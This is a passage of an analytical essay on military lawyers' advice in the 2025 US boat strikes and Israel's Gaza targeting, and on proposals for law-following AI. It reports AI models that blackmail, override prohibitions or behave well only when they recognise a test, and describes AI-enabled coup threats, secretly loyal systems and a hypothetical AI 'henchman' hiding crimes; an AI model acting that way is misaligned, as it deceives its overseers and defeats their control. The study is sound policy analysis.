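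Some official descriptions of the process fit this possibility. Hegseth praised the "rigorous" intelligence and legal work that tied every boat to a designated terrorist organisation. But Pentagon briefers told US officials that the military did not need to identify everyone it killed, only to show a connection to such an organisation or an affiliate, a label that The Intercept's sources called "quite broad". Fox News quoted a claim that dozens of lawyers had watched the strikes and seen the legal basis for them, which would be reassuring if the lawyers were free to dispute that basis.

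Under the Army's rules of professional conduct, a lawyer may not help with conduct that he or she "knows" is criminal, and may ask to withdraw if he or she reasonably believes that it is. The lawyer may also ask to see the legal analysis from higher headquarters, but superiors can refuse to show it, and they can order a lawyer who wants to withdraw to carry on. A junior lawyer who follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question does not break the rules. Secrecy makes it easier to stay silent, because a lawyer who has not read the opinion can hardly claim to know that it is wrong. The article argues that an officer with serious doubts should speak up anyway and put the advice in writing.

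### The second strike on 2 September

The best-documented legal advice in the campaign concerns two people who survived the first attack on the speedboat. They climbed onto the overturned hull and waved while a US aircraft filmed them. About 41 minutes after the first strike, a missile fired on Bradley's orders killed them. Two more missiles sank the wreck.

The Washington Post reported that Hegseth gave a spoken order to "kill everybody" before the operation. Bradley and General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reportedly denied this in closed hearings on 4 December 2025. Hegseth said he had left the room before the second strike, and Bradley accepted that the decision was his own.

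Bradley also told lawmakers that he had "sought advice from his lawyer and then made a decision", according to Special Operations Command, which he now leads. That statement does not include the lawyer's advice. The claim that his staff judge advocate considered the strike lawful comes from one anonymous lawmaker, who told The Intercept what Bradley had said in a classified briefing. According to the lawmaker, there was some debate at first, but nobody in the room was objecting by the time Bradley gave the order.

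The reporter therefore heard about the lawyer's advice from the lawmaker, who had heard about it from Bradley. Bradley had a strong interest in remembering the advice as approval, since a commander who relies on legal advice in good faith is harder to convict. He may still be right, but Liddick's account of saying "no legal objection" while privately uneasy shows how an answer can sound more like approval than the lawyer intended. The command would not let The Intercept interview the lawyer who advised Bradley. Huntley, who called her experienced and professional, said that nobody could know what she had advised without hearing from her.

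One of her former Defense Department colleagues would be "completely shocked" if she thought the boat strikes were lawful, and was sure she knew they were illegal. That colleague and four others called the strikes extrajudicial killings and said they were sad to hear she was involved. Their reaction is evidence of her reputation, but it does not show what she advised.

The law clearly forbids attacking people who are out of the fight because of wounds, shipwreck or surrender. The Pentagon's manual defines the shipwrecked as helpless people in distress at sea. A US official familiar with Bradley's thinking said Bradley had not seen the waving as a "two-arm surrender". Two former judge advocates called that reasoning "ridiculous". Shipwrecked people do not have to surrender to be protected, so whether the waving was a surrender matters less than it seems.

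Anderson and Orpett (2025) consider Bradley's better arguments in *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike*. He said that part of the boat was still afloat and appeared to hold cocaine, and that the two survivors could have drifted to safety, been rescued and gone on trafficking. On one reading, they were continuing a hostile act by trying to turn the wreck over. A wounded soldier who picks up a rifle loses protection, but these two reportedly had no radio and no working boat. Any shipwrecked sailor might be rescued and fight again, so if that possibility were enough to remove protection, the rule against attacking the shipwrecked would protect almost nobody.

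Bradley could also argue that he was attacking the cocaine and that the two deaths were incidental. This depends on the administration's view that the drugs are a lawful target because they earn money for the gangs. Even then, he had to weigh the two lives against the military advantage of destroying any cocaine left after a missile strike and 41 minutes in the sea. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that the United States could have intercepted the boat instead of attacking it. Bradley would have needed to explain why nobody could collect the two people and the remaining cargo from the disabled boat.

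Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision "righteous". But Steven Lepper, formerly the Air Force's second most senior uniformed lawyer, told Bennett and Sagalyn (2025) that it had violated the laws of war. Lepper has a much stronger case on the published facts.

If the lawmaker's account is accurate, the advice failed at the third of the five steps, when the adviser judged whether the act was lawful. Bradley asked his lawyer, who was in the operations centre with the intelligence and targeting specialists. They had longer than the half hour in the invented case of the rocket truck, and nobody was shooting at US troops. The usual explanations for poor legal advice in dynamic targeting, too little time and too little information, therefore do not fit well.

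Fear for their career might have influenced this lawyer, although there is no evidence of what did. Hegseth had dismissed senior military lawyers that February, and Executive Order 14215 had made the president's legal views binding on executive branch employees. Huntley told The Intercept that a judge advocate who kept disputing the basis of a long campaign would typically end up in another job. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that the administration used military lawyers' agreement to get commanders to obey unlawful orders.

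US forces treated later survivors differently. In October 2025 they rescued two men from a semi-submersible and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. After another attack that month they alerted the Mexican navy to a man clinging to wreckage, but searchers did not find him. One official briefed on the campaign took the change as proof that the military knew the September decision was wrong. The change may have been prompted by a lawyer, or by a commander who disliked what he saw on the video. Nobody has yet reported that a lawyer prompted it, but if one did, this would be the campaign's clearest example of legal advice saving lives.

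### Who decides that there is a war

The administration's main defence of the boat strikes is that the president has already answered the legal question. In October 2025, the administration notified Congress that President Trump had "determined" that the smuggling gangs were armed groups whose actions amounted to an armed attack, and that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict with them, a war against a group rather than a state. The classified Office of Legal Counsel opinion reportedly contains the same conclusion. According to The Independent, the New York Times found that the opinion's justification rested entirely on the president's assertions.

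The argument for leaving this decision to the president is serious. He commands the armed forces and sees intelligence that a colonel in Miami does not. If every staff judge advocate could decide separately whether the country was at war, two commands might fight the same enemy under different rules. One of the retired lawyers quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine said that whether a gang is legitimately designated a terrorist group is a policy question on which judge advocates have little input. Sulmasy and Yoo would add that a president, unlike a judge advocate, can be voted out of office.

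Critics reply that a government cannot create an armed conflict by announcing one, because whether a conflict exists depends on the facts. The usual international test requires protracted armed violence between a government and an organised armed group. Anderson and Orpett find that neither part of the test is met. US intelligence agencies reportedly considered Tren de Aragua too decentralised to have a coherent command. Smuggling also differs from an ordinary attack, since most of the people it harms want to buy the drugs and a smuggler who meant to kill them would be destroying the market. The opinion reportedly compares fentanyl to a chemical weapon, but that comparison concerns the drug's physical effects and does not address these differences.

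The terrorist designations that the administration cites authorise only financial sanctions and similar measures. Keitner, a law professor quoted by Defense One, said that none of this authorises killing people who are allegedly transporting drugs. Congress authorised force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it has not authorised force against the gangs.

The critics have the stronger legal argument, but the president's determination still has great practical force because it sets the assumption that everyone below him works from. A judge advocate who rejects it is disputing a finding by the commander-in-chief, which is harder than telling a brigade commander that the estimate of civilian deaths looks low. A legal side-constraint in an AI would have the same weakness if the AI's principal could supply both the facts and the interpretation of the law. However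 strong its rule against killing civilians, the AI would not apply it to people the principal had declared combatants.

The president's determination does not make the second strike of 2 September lawful. The law of war protected the shipwrecked survivors if there was a war, and otherwise they were criminal suspects who could not lawfully be killed because they threatened nobody's life.

### The opinion that nobody may read

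The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion was still secret in late November 2026. Three government officials told The Intercept (2025) that the office had produced it in the summer of 2025 to shield service members from prosecution, amid questions from senior military and civilian lawyers. Officials later told the same outlet that the head of the office did not sign it until days after the first attack, so a lawyer who objected in August was arguing against an unfinished opinion. The administration may have relied on a draft or on spoken advice until the opinion was signed.

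The opinion is better evidence for Kennedy's theory than a general's praise for his lawyers, if the officials are right about its purpose. Kennedy claims that legal approval makes people readier to use force, and in this case people apparently hesitated until the government promised them legal cover. But the three sources are anonymous and are describing other officials' intentions, and no commander has said he would have refused without the opinion.

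The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other groups sued in December 2025 for release of the memo on the boat strikes. On 30 September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected several of the government's reasons for withholding it. ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026) quotes his finding that the Defense Department had treated the memo as its "effective law and policy" on the strikes. That finding matters because a government can keep private advice confidential more easily than the rules it applies. Engelmayer ordered the government to say who had already read the memo and to give him a copy, so that he could decide in private what the public could see.

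The government asked him to reconsider. *'Misapprehension of the law'* (Kalmbacher, 2026) reports that it wanted to keep the list of readers secret. On 20 November the ACLU argued in a further filing that a privilege for communications with the president did not cover the memo, according to *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses* (Kalmbacher, 2026). By comparison, the Office of Legal Counsel published its opinion on the 2011 intervention in Libya within two weeks.

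Congress learned little about the legal advice in the campaign's first months. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that the department had left the two survivors out of several briefings and that senators had learned of them from the press. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House committee, said he wanted to hear from Bradley's lawyer. Six other lawmakers or congressional staff told The Intercept they knew of no briefing by her. To settle the matter, a committee would need her account, the recordings from the operations centre and the August advice from Southern Command's lawyer.

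### How Israel approved targets in Gaza

Israeli military lawyers have more formal power than American ones, including the practical veto that Cohen and Craig described. According to an official Israeli report on the 2014 Gaza war, lawyers review attacks planned in advance, but when targets appear during combat, commanders apply the rules themselves and consult a lawyer if they can. The Israeli military says it followed the law of armed conflict in the far larger war that began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

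The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the Israeli military had loosened its own limits within hours of the Hamas-led attack on 7 October 2023. An order issued at 1 p.m. that day let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each put up to 20 civilians at risk. In earlier wars, the newspaper found, officers had approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian to be hurt. On a few occasions commanders approved attacks on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians. The newspaper interviewed over 100 soldiers and officials, far more sources than any account of the boat strikes has. More than 25 of them had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had continued to act lawfully.

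A limit of 20 civilian deaths settles who may approve a strike, as the brigade commander's limit of zero did in the invented warehouse case. A strike within the limit can still be unlawful, so someone must compare the expected deaths with the value of the target. Twenty deaths might be proportionate if the target is a commander about to launch a major attack, and grossly excessive if he is a junior fighter asleep at home. A busy officer might skip that comparison and assume that any strike within the limit is lawful.

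In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published *Lavender*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about an AI system of that name, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter the system marked. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army's own sample had shown that the system was wrong about one time in ten.

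At that error rate, a list of 37,000 people would wrongly include about 3,700. The military did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of how many people were wrongly killed. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name would need about 206 hours to check the whole list, and a check that short could catch little beyond the most obvious mistakes.

The military replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It described the system as a database that helped analysts compare intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. It also said that it assessed the expected advantage and civilian harm separately for each strike. This directly contradicts what the officers said about how people used the software. The written procedure cannot settle the dispute, because an officer could spend only 20 seconds on the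 independent check it requires.

The lawyers' role is less clear than the software's. One officer told Abraham that the army's international law department had never before given such "sweeping approval" for so much harm to civilians. By that account, the lawyers approved a category of strikes in advance. The general advice that preceded the Shehadeh strike in 2002 also covered a type of target but did not address the people next door. An officer whose strike falls within a limit approved in advance has less reason to call a lawyer, and may not do so. This account of the lawyers' role is an inference from one officer's remark, and the department's advice has not become public.

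On 7 November 2025 Reuters reported, citing five former US officials, that American intelligence had learned in 2024 that some Israeli military lawyers had warned of evidence that could support war crimes charges over the campaign in Gaza. The warnings were not findings of guilt, and Reuters could not establish which incidents they concerned. It is also unclear from the report whether the lawyers warned the commanders who were choosing targets or only one another, and whether anything changed as a result.

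According to the same report, US government lawyers responded by concluding that Washington could lawfully continue to support Israel because it had not gathered its own evidence that Israel was breaking the law. As with Klein's tanker strike, officials were in a safer legal position when they knew less.

In February 2024 Israel's top military lawyer, Military Advocate General Major General Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, warned commanders in a letter that is now public that some soldiers' conduct had crossed the criminal threshold. She mentioned unjustified force, looting and the destruction of property. The letter was about the conduct of troops on the ground, and in it she did not question the limits on civilian deaths in air strikes.

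### Sde Teiman

Tomer-Yerushalmi's career ended over a prosecution. In July 2024 military police detained reservists suspected of severely abusing a Palestinian prisoner at Sde Teiman, a military detention camp in southern Israel. Protesters, including members of parliament, broke into the base to support the suspects. The following month an Israeli television channel broadcast leaked security video that appeared to show part of the abuse. In February 2025 military prosecutors charged five reservists with aggravated abuse and causing serious bodily harm.

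On 31 October 2025 she resigned and admitted that she had approved the leak. She wrote that she had wanted to counter false propaganda against the military's law enforcement authorities. Police arrested her a few days later on suspicion of breach of trust, obstruction of justice and other offences. Defence Minister Israel Katz chose her successor.

The Sde Teiman case involved the treatment of a prisoner after his capture, and nobody has suggested that a lawyer advised on the abuse. It matters for legal advice because the same office both advises commanders and prosecutes soldiers. Some Israeli lawyers told Cohen that they had threatened commanders with prosecution, a threat that works only while their corps can bring charges and withstand the backlash. The backlash over Sde Teiman was so fierce that the head of the corps tried to defend her prosecutors through the press, apparently acting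 in secret and damaging the prosecution's credibility. This gave officers who already saw the corps as hostile a reason to distrust its advice as well.

Splitting the office would remove that problem and end the Military Advocate General's conflict of interest over strikes her own lawyers had cleared, but it would weaken the advisers' threat of prosecution. The Turkel Commission, an official Israeli inquiry, considered the double role in 2013 and left it in place, but recommended more independence for the chief military prosecutor. That might have let someone else take responsibility for the Sde Teiman charges. It would have been less help to the lawyers advising on air strikes, because their careers still depended on a Military Advocate General chosen by the defence minister.

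## Proposals for AI that follows the law while serving an institution

A commander who overrules a lawyer still needs other people to carry out the order. Aircrews, guards and clerks can refuse, stall or tell someone outside the command. According to officials quoted by The Intercept, the government wanted its legal opinion on the boat strikes partly to protect the service members who would carry them out. If AI systems carried out such orders and obeyed whoever controlled them, a government would have nobody to reassure. Some researchers therefore want AI that serves an institution but refuses to break the law for it.

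### The coup argument

Even dictators rely on other people to stay in power, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-enabled coups*, the online summary of their 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. They need soldiers to use armed force and civil servants to run the government. A general who wants to arrest the cabinet has to persuade enough officers to help, and any officer approached may refuse or warn the cabinet.

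Forethought's full report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attacks. Leaders could make a workforce of such systems loyal only to themselves. Someone could also build secret loyalties into the systems that are hard to detect, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest systems. According to the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

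A legal side-constraint mainly protects against an AI workforce loyal only to its leaders. It does much less against a secretly disloyal AI, which only appears to have the constraint, or against people with exclusive access to a system, who may be able to train a version without it.

The argument depends on people refusing unlawful orders, and the evidence from military lawyers is mixed. Mora got the approval of harsh interrogation methods withdrawn, but interrogators had started using them before they were approved. In the September 2025 boat attack, reportedly nobody in the operations centre was objecting by the time Bradley ordered the second strike. Soldiers may be more willing to refuse an order to act against their own parliament than one to act against foreigners abroad, so these cases may understate how many would resist a coup.

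A coup also needs many people to obey at once. As an illustration, suppose a plot needs twenty units, each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all twenty obey is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If copies of one AI ran all twenty units, they would probably all give the same answer, and the plotters' chance of success would be close to 90%. With an AI that reliably refused, that chance would be almost zero. Replacing soldiers with AI could therefore make coups much easier or much harder, depending on how the AI responds to an unlawful order.

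### Law-Following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest proposal for such an AI. It compares two kinds of loyal AI agent, both able to do anything a human expert can do at a computer. An "AI henchman" obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its principal more than it helped, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. It has no reason to testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence, and it might even hide its crimes from the principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. A law-following AI also works for its principal, but it refuses unlawful orders and does not use unlawful means to carry out lawful ones. The rule about means matters because a commander with a henchman could ask for a result without ever having to give an unlawful order.

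The proposal draws on agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. An agent, such as an employee or broker, owes the principal loyalty and obedience but has no duty to follow an unlawful instruction, and is personally liable for an unlawful act even if the principal ordered it. These rules work partly because human agents fear punishment. An AI cannot be imprisoned and has no savings to lose, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build in the respect for law that fear helps produce in people. They note that the law already does something similar with companies. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and a director who deliberately makes a company break the law breaches a duty to the company itself.

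They would also place legal duties directly on the AI, without giving it the rights of a legal person. They call such an entity a "legal actor".

In one of their invented cases, set in 2032, a president who fears losing an election has an AI adviser secretly order a team of military AI agents to kill the rival candidate. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. No human officer needs to handle the order. The president would be immune from prosecution under one disputed reading of a 2024 Supreme Court decision, but the order would still be unlawful, and a law-following AI would refuse it.

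In another case, a human prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI warden deceives the staff in the same way, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a person under the relevant statute and the staff did not know the note was forged.

The proposal is most convincing for clearly illegal acts, such as killing an election opponent. O'Keefe and colleagues focus it mainly on the core of criminal and constitutional law and basic rules on injuring others, and they accept that an AI might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be unlawful. They think the case is strongest for AI that exercises government power, and there they want proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it.

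A simpler safeguard would be to keep AI agents out of government. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on when that would be right, but they doubt it would work as a general rule. The public would lose the benefits of better administration, officials may need trusted AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals might not adopt the same limit.

### When the law is unclear

Legal advisers spend much of their time on questions less clear than the murder of a candidate. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an AI should answer such questions, but they discuss two methods. The AI could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might then reach a very unorthodox conclusion and act on it. Or it could predict how a court would rule, as US federal judges do when they apply state law that the state's highest court has not settled. The prediction would have to exclude the chances of bribing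 a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, which affect what happens to the defendant but not whether the act is lawful.

Predicting how courts would rule is least useful in the kind of work military legal advisers do. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that many of the rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a judge. Even when the Kunduz tanker strike reached the European Court of Human Rights, the judges did not decide whether the strike itself had been lawful.

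It is also hard to get firm answers from the law of armed conflict. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), from a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, includes a case study citing the view that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. The case study also notes that states often consider it largely impossible to define when civilians lose their protection by taking part in the fighting. An AI could still help with such questions by asking what a commander expects a strike to achieve, but it would have little basis for a confident refusal.

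If a single trial judge could change the law for every law-following AI in the country, people would have far more reason to pressure that judge, and one mistaken ruling would do far more damage. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such cases to panels of judges drawn at random from around the country.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law as well as obey it, and warns that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle. In the interrogation dispute, human lawyers outside the Office of Legal Counsel noticed the flaws in Yoo's opinion, and a later head of the office withdrew it. If one model drafted the government's legal opinions and copies of it applied them in the field, a flaw might survive much longer.

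### Criticisms and replies

The most basic criticism is that nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably follows the law. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns of "performative compliance", in which an AI obeys the law during evaluation and breaks it once oversight weakens. The article cites experiments in which AI agents used blackmail and overrode explicit prohibitions, and others in which models recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it.

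O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods give no strong guarantee that an AI will follow the law. This problem would affect any constraint, whether from law, ethics or company rules, so it is not an objection to law in particular. But Hernandez Delgado is right that they offer no technical reason to think law would be easier to build in than other constraints. They recommend tests to detect agents that obey only in some settings, training that makes lawful conduct part of a model's self-image, and monitoring after deployment. They are more optimistic about placing duties on something that is not a legal person, because Spanish and British law already do this with certain investment funds.

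Hernandez Delgado also asks whether the AI should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An AI that followed only the letter would look for loopholes. Beaver did something similar in her memo on interrogation when she applied the wording of the torture statute to methods whose effects she had not researched. An AI that followed the spirit would have to decide what each law was for, which would bring back the disputes about values that the proposal was meant to avoid.

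Supporters can reply that law, unlike morality, at least has recognised texts and procedures for settling disagreements. That reply is good when a court is available but weaker for secret military operations. The better argument for law is its legitimacy. A company that trained its own ethics into a government's AI would be replacing the policy of elected leaders with its own, as Sulmasy and Yoo accused judge advocates of doing. An AI that refused because of a statute would at least be following elected lawmakers.

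In an exchange about O'Keefe's 2022 post *Law-Following AI 1*, a commenter raised the related objection that an AI that followed human preferences would already obey any law that is obviously good in all circumstances. O'Keefe had replied to earlier criticism by saying that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it. That is probably true, but an AI that shared people's preferences would not ignore the law, so the reply does not fully answer the objection.

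Participants at the Cambridge workshop disagreed about whether lawsuits could serve the same purpose. Some thought that liability for their AI's actions would give companies enough reason to prevent harm. Others pointed out that insurers would pay many of the claims, and that insurance had apparently done little to improve cybersecurity. But few disputed that the threat of liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than it restrains human officials, so the military case for law-following AI largely stands.

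The workshop also considered the danger of too much obedience to the law. People resent cameras that catch every minor traffic offence, and AI that obeyed every rule could give force to rules that lawmakers never expected anyone to apply strictly. In war, an autonomous weapon that wrongly refused to engage a lawful target could endanger the troops relying on it. Lawfare also reports a proposal that AI owe duties to many parties, perhaps including the public or the Constitution, and balance them. This might suit the many interests a government decision affects, but it would give the AI more discretion and make its refusals harder to predict.

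Other critics worry that giving legal duties to AI would draw attention away from its developers. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and principals should have their own duty to make sure their agents follow the law. A similar problem could arise inside a command. Most of the US commanders Jones asked held the lawyer responsible for a targeting operation. A commander whose AI is known to refuse unlawful orders may likewise treat every order it accepts as legally approved. The AI would then give the commander the licence to use force that Kennedy attributes to lawyers, even if nobody had asked it for a legal opinion.

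Another design puts the legal check outside the AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) proposes registering each AI system and tying it to an identified legal person accountable for it. Software would compare each act with the system's legal authority and the law in force at the time, and could cut off that authority. Retraining the AI would not remove this check. The check would work well for a rule requiring a general's approval for any strike expected to kill a civilian, but deciding whether nine deaths would be excessive still takes judgement. The paper lists defence use among the design's limits.

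### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Two leading AI developers publish rules for their models that partly resemble a layered design. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI says it aims to make models useful, prevent serious harm, and protect its ability to operate from legal and reputational damage. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the February 2025 version told models to comply with applicable laws, which ruled out taking illegal actions as well as producing illegal content. The 2025 rules also barred using the models for war crimes, persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life.

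Within such limits, OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people might disagree with the result. The company explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one it wants models to pursue independently.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people want, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. This has both parts of a layered design, but the company sets the outer limits rather than a legislature.

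Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude names three kinds of principal, generally trusted in this order: Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. It treats the rule of law as one of many values that Claude should weigh, not as a general constraint on its actions. It does contain a few absolute prohibitions, including one against helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control.

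Anthropic's reasoning closely follows the coup argument. It notes that past seizures of power needed the cooperation of many people, and wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people are gaining it through a fair process, remain accountable, and are acting openly. Claude's support for checks on power should not depend on what the law requires, because laws can change or fail to anticipate what AI makes possible.

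This is the main difference from O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal. A ruler could get around an AI that followed only the law by changing the law first, but Claude might still refuse. The drawback is that a private company then writes the test for whether a government's use of power is legitimate.

Anthropic also limits how Claude may resist. Claude can object and decline to take part, but it should not deceive its principals, sabotage their work or resist retraining. At least for now, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Lieutenant Colonel Korsak, by contrast, eventually took his concerns about the Baghuz strike to the Senate. Claude's constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. An armed force that wanted different rules could therefore ask for a different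 model.

### The AI and the legal adviser compared

An AI built into a command's software could review every strike at any hour, including one ordered at night with no lawyer present, as Colonel Klein's apparently was. This would help most in dynamic targeting, where lawyers have the least time.

But the AI may have only the information that staff enter, whereas a lawyer on the night shift can overhear the analysts arguing or walk across the room to look at a better screen. The AI could partly compensate by searching records itself, but it could not have used the hospital coordinates radioed to Bagram, or the clearer drone video of Baghuz, unless someone had connected it to that radio or video feed.

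An AI has no promotion to lose and doesn't face the social pressure of holding up a strike while twenty people watch, as Liddick did, but its developer or owner can retrain or replace it. The public knew when Hegseth removed senior judge advocates, and Congress has since required notice of such removals. A dismissed lawyer can also testify or talk to a reporter. By contrast, a developer or owner can retrain an AI without announcing it, and one change can reach every copy. Hernandez Delgado suggests a new compliance review whenever a developer substantially retrains a model, which would give outsiders a chance to notice a weakened constraint.

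One advantage of an AI legal adviser is that it can be tested more extensively than a human lawyer. Before relying on it, a command could have it review a thousand invented plans, including some that differ only in the rank of the person asking or in what the commander evidently wants. The results would be less reassuring if the AI recognised the plans as invented.

Copies of an AI share its errors. If three lawyers review a plan, each misses 10% of unlawful plans, and their mistakes are independent, one unlawful plan in a thousand gets past all three. Three copies of an AI that all miss the same 10% would let through one in ten. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This should reduce shared errors, though models trained on similar material may still have some in common.

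Both the adviser and the AI need to know whose reading of the law binds them. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the government's AI agents to reject a legal interpretation issued by the president. An adviser can tolerate some uncertainty on this point. Rives, for example, could tell his superiors that Yoo's opinion was inadequate while it continued to bind the department. An AI that has to carry out the act must either act or refuse, because it cannot put its disagreement in a memo and leave the decision to someone else.

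The AI could accept the government's reading of the law in disputed cases, but refuse an act that would be unlawful on either side's view. The second boat strike of 2 September 2025 was unlawful whether or not there was a war, so the AI could have refused to fire on the two survivors without settling that question. It would still have fired the first missile, because the legality of that strike was disputed. This rule would protect fewer people than the administration's critics want, but it would avoid most cases in which a machine overruled an elected president on a contested question.

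### What refusal adds

The five-step test shows how much it could matter that an AI can refuse to do its part of the work. In an invented example, a command's software sends every plan to an AI legal adviser, so the AI is always asked. When a plan is unlawful, the AI has the necessary facts 90% of the time, then judges correctly 90% of the time, and always reports its conclusion. These commanders are determined, however, and heed the advice only 20% of the time. The share of unlawful plans stopped is

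1.0 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.2 ≈ 0.16

The AI objects to 81% of the unlawful plans but stops only about one in six. Even perfect legal judgement would raise the share stopped to only 18%.

Now suppose that the AI also matches weapons to targets, and refuses to do so when it finds a plan unlawful. One commander in five still gives up after hearing the objection. The others go ahead if they have another tool, and have to stop if they do not. If t is the chance that such a commander has another tool, the share of unlawful plans stopped is

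0.81 × (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − t))

| Chance of having another tool (t) | Unlawful plans stopped |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 100% | 16% |

If a commander can always turn to an alternative, an AI that refuses to help stops no more plans than one that only advises, although its refusal may cause a delay and leave a record. The alternative could be a rival company's model, an older version of the same model, or a staff officer who can still match weapons to targets by hand. A commander who expects a refusal may go straight to the alternative, in which case the AI never reviews the plan.

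Buying from several suppliers reduces shared errors, but it also lets a commander turn to another model when one refuses, unless every supplier's model has the same constraint. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the constraint a legal requirement for sensitive government work, possibly enforced through chips that run only certified agents. But the executive branch would have to apply that requirement to itself, so Congress or the courts would need some way to check that it complied.

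Refusals would also stop some lawful strikes. Suppose that 20 of a command's 1,000 plans are unlawful, and that the AI refuses about 16 of them, along with 5% of the 980 lawful plans, which is 49. About three quarters of its refusals would then be mistakes. Commanders would have an honest reason to want another tool, and the few who wanted to break the law could give the same reason.

A command could instead send each refused plan to a human lawyer who does not answer to the commander and has the authority to release it. The lawyer would review about 65 plans instead of 1,000, and could spend far more time on each. But a commander who wanted an unlawful plan released would then need to persuade only that lawyer.

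## How AI models have performed in legal tests and military use

Researchers have begun to test how often AI models break the law of armed conflict in simulated battles, and whether they refuse unlawful orders. The best models can state the rules correctly and refuse most openly illegal requests, but they make more mistakes when they plan an attack themselves. The US military already uses AI models in war, but outsiders have very little evidence of how they perform there.

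### Three tests of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did very well on two of three tests of the law of armed conflict. In the first test, which Hernandez Delgado describes, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models 322 prompts that asked for unlawful help, such as advice on targeting civilians or using prohibited weapons. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests, and GPT-4o refused over 98%.

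The second was *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an exam of 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military rules, given to 21 models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 shared the top score of 95.4%. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and offer a significant military advantage. The correct answer only restates the rules of proportionality and precautions, so a model can pick it without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which a commander would need to know.

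GPT-4o did much worse when it had to choose targets itself. For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of a crisis in the air, 30 for each of three models. In each simulation, one model controlled all six countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country could take three actions from a menu of 30, half of which were strikes. Five of the strikes hit military targets, five hit targets with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five hit civilian places: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall counted every strike on a civilian place as a violation of the rule of distinction.

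| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3). A model that picked actions at random would have attacked civilian places about 42 times, so even Llama 3.1 mostly avoided them. The models also grew less careful as the fighting went on. Average expected civilian deaths for strikes on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

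Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the options they were given were strikes. No human officers played the same game, so the results cannot show whether a human staff would have done better. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates are out of date.

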